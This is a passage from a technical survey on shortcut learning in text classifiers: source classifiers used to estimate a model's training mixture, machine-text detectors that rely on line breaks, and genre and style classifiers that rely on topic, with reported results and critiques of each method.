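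Suh and Chang found a larger loss. They trained models to imitate the users in each chat collection and compared the models in pairs, giving both the same goals and the same chatbot to talk to. Classifiers trained on real conversations identified the source of the simulated ones 59% to 75% of the time, against 50% by chance. For ShareGPT and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with paid crowd workers, accuracy was 97.1% on real conversations and 72.2% on simulated ones. Part of the drop comes from the design, because identical goals gave the simulated users less room to differ in subject, and any classifier that had relied on subject in real conversations lost that evidence.

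### Estimating what a model was trained on

Developers usually train a model on a mixture of sources and often do not publish the proportions. If a model produces text resembling each source about as often as it saw that source in training, a classifier can estimate the proportions from the model's output. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) tried this on 100,000 texts generated by MAP-NEO 7B, whose training mixture is documented. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, suggests that engineers could use mixtures recovered from strong closed models as starting points for their own.

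Mansour and Heckel tested the idea on two models whose training data proportions Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) had published in *SlimPajama-DC*. One was trained on 75.8% Common Crawl, 9.1% code from GitHub, 7.9% books and 7.3% Wikipedia. The other was trained on those four sources plus C4 (26.7%), scientific papers from ArXiv (4.6%) and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange (3.3%). Mansour and Heckel generated 2,048 texts from each model, again starting from single tokens, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. These counts give the share form of a domain score, with several categories instead of two.

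The estimates were close to the true proportions for most sources, but not for C4 and Common Crawl, because the classifier assigned some Common Crawl text to C4. It made the same mistake on the four-source model, which had not trained on C4, but it assigned almost none of that model's output to ArXiv or Stack Exchange.

Mansour and Heckel consider the confusion unsurprising because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl. But this overlap may not fully explain it. Their six-way classifier, with C4 and Common Crawl as separate categories, was 98.3% accurate on real text from RedPajama-1T, the collection from which SlimPajama was made. Even if every error had involved text from those two sources, it would have classified about 95% of their texts correctly. The two sources may therefore be harder to tell apart in the models' output than in real text.

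Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, tried to correct for such confusion. Their method extends the correction for known error rates to many categories:

1. Run the classifier on real texts from each source i, and record the average probability Cᵢⱼ that it gives to each source j.
2. Run it on the generated texts, and record the average probability pⱼ that it gives to each source j.
3. Find the proportions π₁, …, π_K, none negative and adding up to 1, that come closest to satisfying pⱼ = π₁C₁ⱼ + π₂C₂ⱼ + … + π_K C_Kⱼ for every j.

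With two sources, the standard correction follows from the equation, and both assume that the classifier mistakes one source for the other at the same rates in generated texts as in real ones.

Luo and colleagues score an estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, which is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true proportions. With six broad sources, overlap was 95.1% for LLaMA-1 7B and 94.5% for OLMo-1B. The correction added less than two percentage points in both cases, as expected when a classifier makes few errors on real text.

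These overlaps are less impressive when compared with a trivial guess that the whole mixture is web pages. For OLMo-1B, the true share of web pages was 81.1%, so that guess would have had an overlap of 81.1%. For OLMo-2, the true share was 95.5%. The method estimated 85.0% and reached an overlap of 89.2%, which is lower than the 95.5% the guess would have had. For OLMo-3, the method did better, with an overlap of 86.4% against 76.9% for the guess.

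Errors on the smaller sources were large in relative terms. ArXiv papers made up 2.3% of the mixture for OLMo-1B, but the method estimated 0.09%. Books made up 12.6% for OLMo-3, but it estimated 3.4%. This may be partly because the published proportions count tokens, while the estimates give every generated text equal weight. A book or paper is much longer than a typical web page, so it contributes many tokens but only one beginning, and a model that starts from a single token may rarely begin such a document.

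Overlap was lower with finer categories. It was between 62% and 66% for models trained on 17 sources, and 30% for one trained on 87 programming languages. When Luo and colleagues treated C4 and Common Crawl as separate sources, the overlap for LLaMA-1 7B fell from 95.1% to 42.4%. They conclude that a classifier cannot distinguish the two, which is hard to reconcile with Mansour and Heckel's result on real text. However, Luo and colleagues trained their classifier on far less data, 5,000 documents per source.

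The estimates also depended on the prompt. For OLMo-1B, neutral prompts gave an overlap of 94.5%, while prompts that asked for explanatory writing gave 22.7%. For Amber-13B, neutral prompts gave 78.9% and conversational ones 92.4%. Luo and colleagues chose neutral prompts because they worked best across the general-purpose models, but someone auditing a closed model cannot check whether neutral prompts suit it. The method also cannot discover a source that is missing from the list, because it divides all of the output among the listed sources.

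### Where a text came from and what it is about

In these experiments, layout is legitimate evidence because the label "DCLM-Baseline" refers to a text's provenance, meaning its source and the programs that processed it. Those programs produce the blank lines. Using the blank lines to classify a text would be a shortcut only if the label were meant to capture something else, such as subject matter.

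The 15-point loss after stripping therefore reflects the removal of evidence that is useful for identifying a text's provenance but should not count when identifying its subject.

Suppose an evaluator measured how much of a model's output was educational by the share that the three-way classifier assigned to FineWeb-Edu. Mansour and Heckel print a text from DCLM-7B that explains how aluminium chloride forms and reacts. The correct provenance label for that text is DCLM-Baseline, so the evaluator would count it as non-educational. Improving the classifier would not help, because a classifier that identified provenance perfectly would assign none of DCLM-7B's output to FineWeb-Edu, even if all of it were educational.

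The category names make this misreading easy. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 on data in which 5%, 10% or 20% of the tokens came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection for testing whether models produce abusive text. They added a "toxic" category to the classifier, and its estimates were 7.9%, 12.0% and 22.7% respectively. These estimates rise with the models' exposure to the collection, but they may not reflect how much abusive language the models produce, because the collection consists of short extracts from web pages and the classifier may have recognised their format. Luo and colleagues recommend using the estimate to decide which models to examine first, not to replace testing the output for toxicity.

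Layout is limited even as evidence of provenance. Blank lines between sentences indicate only that someone extracted the text with resiliparse, so a model trained on another team's resiliparse-extracted web pages might well appear to have trained on DCLM-Baseline. Any software that tidies the spacing of a model's output also removes the blank lines, and a classifier that had learned to rely on them might then fail. A classifier trained on stripped text would still have other cues to use, as the 72.4% for C4 and FineWeb shows.

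Many domain judges may accidentally classify texts by source, because their in-domain texts come from one source and the others from another. In Suh and Chang's matched subsets, classifiers told collections with the same mix of topics apart about 75% of the time or more, which suggests how much a classifier can gain from recognising the source. A better test of a biomedical judge than the usual held-out one would include biomedical and economics abstracts from the same website, and biomedical abstracts from websites absent from the judge's training data.

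## Detectors of machine-written abstracts that read line breaks

Blank lines helped Mansour and Heckel's classifiers identify the source of a page. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that line breaks are also a shortcut in public benchmarks for detectors, which are classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Detectors judge authorship rather than subject matter, but the cue gets into the training data in the same way, and most of the tests and remedies would also work on a domain judge.

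### A classifier that reads no words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined ten collections of scientific text from six benchmarks. Each collection contains human documents and documents that language models wrote from scratch. Three of the benchmarks (M4, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and COLING-2025 GenAI Task 1) share much of their data, and each supplies one collection of arXiv abstracts and one of peer reviews. *M4* (2023) reports that the models wrote their abstracts from paper titles. The human and machine abstracts therefore cover similar subjects, so a detector has to tell them apart by something other than subject.

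Voznyuk and Grabovoy built a surface probe to test how well a detector could perform without recording which words a text contains. Of its 27 features, four measure length, four measure word shape and variety (such as average word length), ten measure the rates of punctuation marks, and five measure the rates of other surface markers, such as digits, capitals and LaTeX commands. The remaining four describe format by measuring the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

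They tested it by five-fold cross-validation on up to 10,000 documents per class. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts. The last column is for a classifier that uses only words and word pairs.

| Collection | Probe (macro-F1) | Probe after normalisation (macro-F1) | Four format features (AUC) | Words only (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
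| M4, arXiv abstracts | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4, peer reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval-2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING-2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
| IDMGSP, paper introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science abstracts | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
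| GPABench2, physics abstracts | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT, computer science abstracts | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

On the arXiv abstracts, the four format features alone almost separate the classes, and the probe beats the word-based classifier. Normalisation here replaces line breaks and repeated spaces with single spaces, and curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones. It lowers the probe's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on these abstracts and by less than 0.03 everywhere else.

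GPABench2 and CHEAT have almost no format cue, yet the probe still scores 0.83 to 0.94 on them, mainly because average word length differs between the classes. Voznyuk and Grabovoy consider this difference in word length a real difference in style and therefore legitimate evidence of authorship.

They also compare the probe with the winners of two competitions, who scored 0.975 (accuracy) and 0.831 (macro-F1). These scores come from different test sets. *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) included arXiv abstracts in the training and development data but tested the entrants on student essays. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) also drew its training and test texts from different datasets. Its baseline, a fine-tuned RoBERTa, was 96.2% accurate on held-out texts from the training sources and 74.9% on the test set.

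Comparing scores on the same abstracts is fairer. The probe scored 0.951 to 0.997, while the best of the three detectors that Voznyuk and Grabovoy tried first scored 0.868. However, two of those detectors were not trained on the benchmarks, and the third, DeBERTa, cannot represent line breaks.

### How the line breaks got into the data

The human abstracts kept the line breaks of their source. Their median line is 76 characters, which suggests software that wraps text at 80 characters. The machine abstracts came straight from the models' APIs as single blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters. In Freeburg's terms, the two classes had passed through different operators.

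Every human abstract in the M4 and SemEval collections contains a double space, compared with about 2% of the machine abstracts. Labeling a SemEval abstract as human whenever it contains a double space is therefore correct 99% of the time.

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) warn in *M4GT-Bench* that repeated line breaks and bullet points could help detectors, and report removing line breaks from the human arXiv abstracts they added to M4. M4GT-Bench and the SemEval competition both list 15,998 human arXiv abstracts. Yet Voznyuk and Grabovoy found line breaks in every human abstract in the SemEval training data, so the line breaks were apparently not removed from that release. When Wang and colleagues' annotators were asked to work out who or what had written a text, they picked out human ones partly by their stray line breaks and spaces.

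The COLING-2025 data is partly repaired. Double spaces no longer identify human abstracts (4.3% contain one, compared with 6.8% of machine abstracts), but 90.6% of human abstracts still contain a line break, compared with 26.3% of machine abstracts. With equal numbers of each, labelling abstracts with a line break as human and the rest as machine-written would be correct about 82% of the time.

The pattern is reversed in IDMGSP, a collection of paper introductions, where 24% of the machine-written introductions contain a line break and none of the human-written ones do.

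### Testing whether a detector uses the cue

A high probe score means that a detector could use the cue. To find out whether one does, Voznyuk and Grabovoy change the format of a machine-written text and score it again:

1. For each collection, measure the format of the human texts and of the machine texts separately. Each profile records the distribution of line lengths and the rates of double spaces, curly quotation marks and long dashes.
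2. Strip the machine-written text x of its format by normalising it.
3. Impose the human profile by wrapping the lines at lengths drawn from it and adding double spaces, quotation marks and dashes at its rates. The result, x_H, is a format counterfactual.
4. Delete everything except letters and digits from x and x_H, and check that the remaining characters are identical.
5. Make a placebo, x_M, by imposing the machine profile on the stripped text in the same way.
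6. Run the detector on all the versions.

The check in step 4 ensures that no word has changed. It ignores punctuation, so it would miss an edit that turned 3.5 into 35, but the operations in steps 2 and 3 make no such edits. The placebo measures how much the detector's output changes when an edit does not make the text look more human.

The first measure is the Artifact Reliance Score (ARS). Let T be the set of machine-written texts that the detector classified correctly in their original format. Then

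ARS = (number of texts in T whose x_H the detector calls human) / (number of texts in T)

placebo ARS = (number of texts in T whose x_M the detector calls human) / (number of texts in T)

net ARS = ARS − placebo ARS

The second measure uses the detector's score s(x), its estimate between 0 and 1 that a machine wrote the text. It is the average fall in score under the human profile minus the average fall under the placebo, over all the machine-written texts:

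net margin = mean of [s(x) − s(x_H)] − mean of [s(x) − s(x_M)]

The original score s(x) cancels, so the net margin is the mean of s(x_M) − s(x_H), the difference in score between two formats of the same words.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy prefer the margin because T is not a random sample. If a detector recognises few machine texts, those are probably the ones whose format looks most machine-like, and imposing the human profile changes them the most. Net ARS can therefore exaggerate a detector's reliance on format. The margin includes every machine text and needs no decision threshold. However, if a detector already gives most machine texts low scores, those scores have little room to fall, so Voznyuk and Grabovoy report recall alongside both measures.

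They tested three public detectors, none trained on these benchmarks, on 500 machine-written texts from each collection. The first, the HC3 detector, was released with a dataset of human and ChatGPT answers. OpenAI built the second to recognise output from GPT-2. The third, RADAR, was trained against a model that paraphrased text to evade it. The first three columns of figures are averages over the three arXiv collections.

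| Detector | Recall on machine texts, arXiv | Net ARS, arXiv | Net margin, arXiv | Net margin, IDMGSP | Net margin, CHEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC3 | 0.376 | 48.5% | 0.225 | −0.171 | −0.010 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | 0.437 | 30.7% | 0.132 | −0.005 | 0.000 |
| RADAR | 0.274 | 11.5% | −0.004 | 0.046 | 0.001 |

The HC3 detector relies on format the most. On the M4 abstracts, it recognised 183 of the 500 machine texts, and its net ARS of 57.9% corresponds to about 106 of those. Across the three arXiv collections, net ARS ranged from 42% to 58%. The paper's abstract says rewrapping reverses 20% to 27% of a detector's correct decisions, but those figures match the net margins, which are changes in score rather than reversed decisions.

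The two measures differ for RADAR, whose net ARS suggests some reliance on format but whose margin is almost zero. Selection could explain this, since RADAR recognised only 27% of the machine abstracts. The new format may also have raised some scores and lowered others, which an average would hide.

IDMGSP serves as a control because its human texts are the ones without line breaks. A detector that takes line breaks as a sign of human authorship should therefore produce a negative result here, which selection could not explain because it could only raise the measures. The HC3 detector's result was negative. Imposing the machine profile, which adds line breaks, reversed 41.8% of its correct decisions, compared with 7.9% for the human profile. On CHEAT, where the two classes have nearly the same format, its margin was close to zero, as expected.

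The control gives less support to the result for OpenAI's detector, whose margin was 0.132 on the arXiv abstracts but −0.005 on IDMGSP. Either this detector uses line breaks in abstracts but not in introductions, or something else contributed to the arXiv figure.

When Voznyuk and Grabovoy made the opposite edit, giving human texts the machine format, no detector changed more than 2% of its correct decisions. All three detectors label nearly every human text as human, with recall above 0.95, so removing one sign of human authorship rarely changes the label.

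### Line breaks and tokenizers

A tokenizer splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. If the tokenizer drops line breaks, the model cannot learn to use them. Voznyuk and Grabovoy fine-tuned two models of similar design, RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, and tested them on held-out texts from the same collections. RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps line breaks and repeated spaces, but DeBERTa's does not.

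| arXiv abstracts from | Surface probe | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.687 |
| SemEval-2024 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.711 |
| COLING-2025 | 0.951 | 0.995 | 0.773 |

DeBERTa's macro-F1 is close to that of the probe on normalised text (0.73 to 0.75). Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute the gap between the two models to the tokenizers, though they accept that a larger or better-tuned DeBERTa might score higher. RoBERTa's advantage probably comes from a cue unrelated to authorship, so someone who saw only this table could wrongly conclude that RoBERTa is much better at detecting machine-written text.

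DeBERTa's tokenizer was made with the SentencePiece library. *SentencePiece* (2018) explains that the library normalises text first and preserves only the result, so anything the normalisation settings remove never reaches the model. *TokSuite* (2025) notes that some tokenizers reduce tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, which often stops a model from understanding code, while others preserve them all.

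Domain judges also differ in whether they can read line breaks. The original BERT tokenizer also discards them, so a judge built on BERT cannot learn from blank lines, but it can still learn from bullets, heading words and punctuation. A counterfactual that changed only the spacing would leave such a judge's scores unchanged and would not show how much it relies on those other cues.

### Normalising or reweighting the training data

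Voznyuk and Grabovoy next trained detectors on each collection and tested them on the other nine, after removing test documents that nearly duplicated training ones. RoBERTa detectors trained on raw arXiv abstracts had a macro-F1 of 0.333 on each of the four collections outside the M4 family, the same score a detector would get on a balanced test set by giving every text the same label. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for that label, so its F1 is 0.667 for that class and 0 for the other, which average to 0.333.

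Normalising the text before training raised the average on those four collections from 0.333 to 0.652. The gain depended on the training data. Detectors trained on the COLING-2025 abstracts reached about 0.74, but those trained on the M4 abstracts reached only 0.53, close to the score of about 0.5 from random guessing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy call the four collections format-clean, although one of them must be IDMGSP, where line breaks are associated with the opposite label.

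The trade-off was a lower score on familiar data, with a drop of 0.225 on the arXiv collections. This drop would be expected if the lost score came from a shortcut.

| Training data for RoBERTa | Same collection | Other collections | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
| Normalised text | 0.907 | 0.692 | 0.216 |
| With reweighting | 0.836 | 0.657 | 0.179 |

On average across all ten collections, normalisation narrowed the gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar data by a third. About 70% of that reduction came from lower scores on familiar data, and the rest came from a 0.030 improvement on unfamiliar data. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would prefer reweighting, which had the smallest gap but also the lowest scores. Normalisation changed almost nothing for DeBERTa, which already could not represent line breaks.

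Reweighting keeps the shortcut in the data but gives less weight to the texts that it predicts well. The method needs a bias model, meaning a classifier that uses only the suspected shortcut. Voznyuk and Grabovoy used the surface probe. If p is the probability that the probe gives to a text's correct label, the text's weight in training is

weight = 1 − p

They then divided the weights by their mean and capped them at 10. The detector should learn mostly from texts that are hard for the probe.

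The arXiv abstracts include hardly any such texts. The probe gives most of the abstracts a p of about 0.99, so almost every text gets a weight close to zero. Dividing the weights by their mean restores their overall size but makes the few exceptions very influential. Suppose that 98 of 100 texts have a p of 0.99 and the other two have a p of 0.05. After rescaling and capping, each of the 98 has a weight of about 0.35 and each of the two has a weight of 10, so two texts carry 37% of the total. On the SemEval abstracts, the detector ended up giving every text the same label. All the exceptions to the double-space rule in that data are machine-written, which may have pushed the detector towards a single answer.

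Reweighting did slightly better where the probe was less certain. Scores on other collections rose from 0.733 to 0.748 for detectors trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, and from 0.669 to 0.684 for those trained on IDMGSP. These gains are about as large as the variation in the overall averages between training runs. Reweighting can only emphasise counterexamples already in the data, and there are too few of them when a cue is nearly perfect.

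### What the probe predicts

The surface probe takes little enough compute to run on any dataset before release, and Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing its score with the data. Across the ten collections, the HC3 detector's net ARS had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the probe's macro-F1 and 0.77 with the AUC of the four format features. The word-based classifier's score did not predict reliance on format. These correlations are only a rough guide because there are just ten collections, and six of them come from the same family.

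The probe did not predict which training collections would produce detectors that fail on other collections. Its correlation with the drop in score on other collections was −0.16. The correlations for the format features and for net ARS were also negative, and none of these correlations was distinguishable from zero.

This may seem odd given the collapse of the detectors trained on arXiv abstracts. One likely reason is that the nine other collections include two more sets of arXiv abstracts with similar line breaks, where the shortcut still works. Another is that detectors also fail for reasons unrelated to format. Those trained on GPABench2's computer science abstracts, which have almost no format cue, scored 0.995 on held-out abstracts but about 0.73 on other collections. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the features most useful to detectors on familiar data were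 also the most sensitive to formatting, text length and a change of domain. A low probe score therefore makes failure caused by format less likely, but an evaluator still has to test the classifier on text from other sources.

### Randomising format in both classes

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, keep line breaks in the training data but make them uninformative. They train their detector partly on more than a million pairs, each pairing a human-written passage from an arXiv paper with a language model's rewrite of it. The human passages often had line breaks from their LaTeX source, while the rewrites usually did not. Line-break density alone distinguished the two in 93% of pairs.

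During training, Li and colleagues remove or insert line breaks with a probability of 0.75, regardless of who wrote the text. They also remove markdown, such as headings, bullets and tables, from 75% of the texts that have it and add it to 25% of those that lack it. After the changes to line wrapping, the density of line breaks distinguishes only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Randomising the line breaks adds the combinations of content and format that were missing in "How a format cue raises the score: a worked calculation". The training data then includes human text in a single block and machine text with wrapped lines, so a rule based on line breaks makes many errors in training. Reweighting could not add these combinations because it creates no new examples.

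The fall from 93% to 56% describes the training data, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much randomisation improves the detector. They trained several versions, each with one component removed, but none without the randomisation.

The closest test concerns a related component, a penalty for giving different scores to two randomly formatted versions of the same text. In the worst format tested, the detector wrongly flagged 16 of 186 human texts (8.60%) without the penalty and 3 (1.61%) with it. When Li and colleagues also normalised the texts before scoring, the detector wrongly flagged one (0.54%) with or without the penalty.

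Normalising before scoring also helped some existing detectors, without any retraining. Li and colleagues put 400 human-written passages into eight formats, including lists, tables and chat layouts, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. ModernBERT-Detect flagged 7.7% in its worst format, and normalisation reduced this to 0.8%. Normalisation did not help a detector that already flagged only 0.5%. An evaluator using a domain judge should normalise the judge's training texts as well. If the in-domain training texts all had headings and lists, removing these only at scoring time could make every generated text look out of domain.

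Li and colleagues also compare how much a detector's score changes when a model rewrites a human passage and when only the format changes. The ratio of the first median change to the second was 0.9 for ModernBERT-Detect, so reformatting changed its score slightly more than rewriting did. The ratio was 31.7 for MELD without normalisation.

### Applying the methods to a judge of subject matter

The surface probe works unchanged on a domain judge's training data, but some of its features have a different meaning there. Rates of digits, capitals and LaTeX commands carry little information about subject when both classes cover similar papers, but they would help to separate physics from history. A high score from all 27 features would therefore not prove that the data contain a format shortcut. The four format features and the rates of headings and list markers are a safer choice.

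For the counterfactual test, the in-domain and out-of-domain texts in the judge's training data take the place of the human and machine texts. To test for inflated scores, the evaluator should impose the in-domain format on off-topic texts and use the out-of-domain format as the placebo. With p(x) as the judge's probability that x is in-domain, the margin becomes

net margin = mean of [p(x_in) − p(x_out)] over off-topic texts

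where x_in and x_out are the same text in the two formats. A positive value means that the format alone makes off-topic text look more in-domain. The evaluator should repeat the comparison on in-domain texts to see whether the judge rejects good content in an unfamiliar format. The detectors reacted strongly to one edit and hardly at all to its opposite, so a test in one direction is not enough.

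A medical abstract would fail the check on letters and digits if an edit added the heading "Methods", even though the heading gives no information about the abstract's subject. An evaluator could exempt a fixed list of headings and still require all other letters and digits to match.

The effects may be smaller for a biomedical judge because it can use medical vocabulary as well as format, whereas subject matter could not help detectors separate the human and machine abstracts in M4.

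Rule-based normalisation can join wrapped lines and delete bullets, but it leaves the clipped phrases of a list unchanged, and a judge could learn to recognise those instead. Turning the list into connected prose requires rewording it, usually with a language model, as in "Training the judge on rewritten text".

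## Genre and style classifiers, where topic is the shortcut

Unlike a judge of subject matter, which should ignore how a text looks, a classifier of genre or style should ignore the text's subject. Genre is the kind of text, such as a news report, a review or a set of instructions, and style is the manner of writing, such as formal or Shakespearean English. Either can occur with almost any subject, so subject is the shortcut here.

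### Genre classifiers when the topic changes

In real collections, each genre favours certain topics. *Utilizing a Transparency-driven Environment toward Trusted Automatic Genre Classification* (2018), a study of historical newspapers, found that reviews were always about cultural products, while reports were more often about sport or court hearings. It concluded that its most accurate classifiers were probably classifying topics, and that training on equal numbers of articles per genre did not fully solve the problem. An early remedy was to hide the topic from the classifier. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) gave its genre classifier only the most common words and replaced each rarer word with a part-of-speech tag such as "noun".

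Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, measured how much worse genre classifiers perform when the topic changes. They combined six sources, each consisting mostly of one genre: opinion articles, Stack Exchange discussions, agency news, personal blogs, Wikipedia articles and Amazon reviews. They labelled the topics with a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The model had found 25 topics in a large collection of British web pages. For each topic, they trained one genre classifier on the texts that scored highest for it and another on the texts that scored lowest, then tested both on new texts about the topic. The table gives RoBERTa's F1, in percent, averaged over the 25 topics.

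| Training texts per genre | Trained on the topic | Trained off the topic | Off the topic, plus synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 65.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 81.7 |

RoBERTa lost between 16 and 30 points when the topic changed, and BERT lost about as much. Roussinov and Sharoff summarise the loss as 20 to 30 points.

The 94.9% may overstate how well the classifier recognises genre. Each genre came from a single source, so a classifier could score well by recognising the source, as in "Classifiers that recognise web datasets, and what they say of model output". Roussinov and Sharoff reduced this risk by deleting numbers and punctuation and by using 1,000-character extracts from random positions. Human raters scored 93%, slightly below RoBERTa.

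### Writing every genre on the missing topic

Their remedy was to generate the missing training texts. If the training data contain nothing about sport, for example, the method works as follows:

1. Score every word w in a document D by how strongly it belongs to the document's topics. If the word occurs n times, its score is n × [L(D,1) × L(w,1) + … + L(D,25) × L(w,25)], where L(D,t) and L(w,t) are the topic model's scores for the document and the word on topic t. Keep the ten highest-scoring words in their original order.
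2. For each genre, fine-tune a copy of T5, a small language model from Google, to reproduce the training documents of that genre from their keywords.
3. Extract keywords from unlabelled documents about sport and give them to all six generators.
4. Add the output to the training set, labelled with the generator's genre, until there is one synthetic text for each real one.

Every generator receives keywords on the same topic, so those words do not indicate the genre. The generated texts can help even when they are poor. For example, given keywords from a review of the reggae album *Catch a Fire*, the encyclopaedia generator wrote about a performer called Eve, "the master of wits' composition".

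The synthetic texts raised average F1 by 3 to 6 points, depending on the model and the amount of training data. This recovered between a tenth and a quarter of the F1 lost when the topic changed. Results for single topics varied far more. Roussinov and Sharoff mention a rise from 57.6 to 73.0 on one topic. With 30 training texts per genre, RoBERTa's score on sport rose from 49.0 to 75.5, but with 100 it fell from 70.2 to 64.6, so the averages are a better guide than the largest gains.

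The gain depended on both the topic and the genre of the synthetic texts. With 1,000 real texts per genre, adding synthetic texts made from off-topic keywords gave an F1 of 78.6, no better than using the real texts alone. Shuffling the genre labels also removed the gain.

Newer language models can write about a topic without a list of keywords, but they tend to repeat its name. *SHELF* (2026), which presents a set of synthetic documents for testing library classification, found that telling one model not to use the topic words as labels reduced such repetition from 82.2% to 4.4%, but also made the documents cover their topics less well. The repetition is harmless for a genre classifier as long as every genre covers the same topics, but it would give a judge of subject matter a new shortcut.

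### Telling a language model what to ignore

A prompted language model can take instructions about which features to use. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina, 2024) tested several models by giving them a few labelled examples of two genres and asking them to classify new texts. GPT-4o was right 90.4% of the time when the examples were on the same topic as the new texts, but only 68.8% when the examples were on other topics.

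A more detailed prompt told the model to look at formality, tone, sentence structure, purpose and similar features, and not to use subject matter or length. It also listed topics to ignore. This prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy with off-topic examples to 76.0%, recovering a third of the loss. For Claude 3 Opus, it recovered about half.

The largest gain came on a different task, detecting machine-written text, where the detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.2% to 85.2%. With the basic prompt and on-topic examples, GPT-4o reached only 82.8%, so the detailed prompt probably helped in other ways besides making the model ignore the topic.

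Roussinov and colleagues also removed parts of the genre prompt. Without the list of genre features, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 72.8%, and without the description of topical features to avoid, it fell to 74.4%. The test had 250 texts, so these drops amount to eight texts and four texts.

### Style classifiers trained on shared content

Parallel texts, which express the same content in different styles, allow a more controlled test. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa to tell two English translations of the Bible apart and varied how many passages the two classes shared. They define the overlap as

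α = 1 − I(C;S) / H(S)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and I(C;S) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the passage is known. If no passage appears in both classes, the passage determines the translation and α is 0. If every passage appears in both, the passage gives no clue and α is 1.

| α in training | Accuracy when α = 0 in the test | Accuracy when α = 1 in the test |
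|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.4 | 84.2% | 75.5% |
| 0.8 | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The classifier trained without shared passages had the highest accuracy on data like its training data, but did little better than guessing when content no longer helped. The one trained on fully shared passages scored about the same on both tests. As with the two invented judges, the classifier with lower held-out accuracy was the better judge. Partial sharing also helped, and accuracy on the harder test had reached its maximum by α = 0.8.

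Liu and colleagues also checked how much the classifiers had retained about content. A simple program could use the internal activity of the classifier trained at α = 0 to match a passage to its counterpart in another translation more than 70% of the time. With the classifier trained at α = 1, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Other researchers have built similar contrasts into style embeddings, which represent a text's style as a list of numbers. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes several methods. One contrasts an author's text with another person's text from the same conversation, one masks content words at random, and one trains on near-exact paraphrases that vary in 40 known style features. Comparisons between such methods need care because a model's training data can overlap with the test data. According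 to *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, the StyleDistance models had trained on two of the eleven datasets it uses to test whether embeddings are independent of content. Excluding those two reduced their lead over a rival to about 2 percentage points.

If a judge of style depends on content, an evaluator can at least measure how much. In *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted language models to write research abstracts in a particular author's style. Their judge compared each abstract with examples from 203 authors and selected the closest author. It identified the author of 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% by chance.

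When a language model wrote abstracts from outlines of an author's papers, without seeing any of the author's writing, the judge also assigned 31.0% of them to that author. Those abstracts had the author's subject but not the author's style, so Popp and colleagues use 31.0% as the baseline for every score. Their closest imitation scored 49.8%, about 85% of the way from the baseline to the 53.2% for real abstracts.

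They also tried the reverse, using the same imitation model to write abstracts of other people's papers in the target author's style. The judge assigned only 0.3% of these abstracts to the target author. Either the judge could not recognise the style on an unfamiliar subject or the model had failed to reproduce it there, and the experiment cannot show which.

### The share accepted in style transfer

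Style transfer means rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content, as in Liu and Koehn's medical and Shakespearean rewriting. Researchers commonly report style accuracy, the share of rewritten texts that a style classifier assigns to the target style, along with measures of content preservation and fluency.

A style accuracy score depends on whatever shortcuts its classifier has learned. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, gives the example of turning Dickens into modern prose. The name "Oliver" is common in Dickens and rare in modern fiction, so a classifier trained on the two collections will treat it as a sign of Dickens's style. Given "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success", a good system would keep "Oliver" and replace words such as "deemed". But a system trained only to match the modern collection is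 more likely to produce "Karl enjoyed the party in LA", and the classifier would probably accept it as modern.

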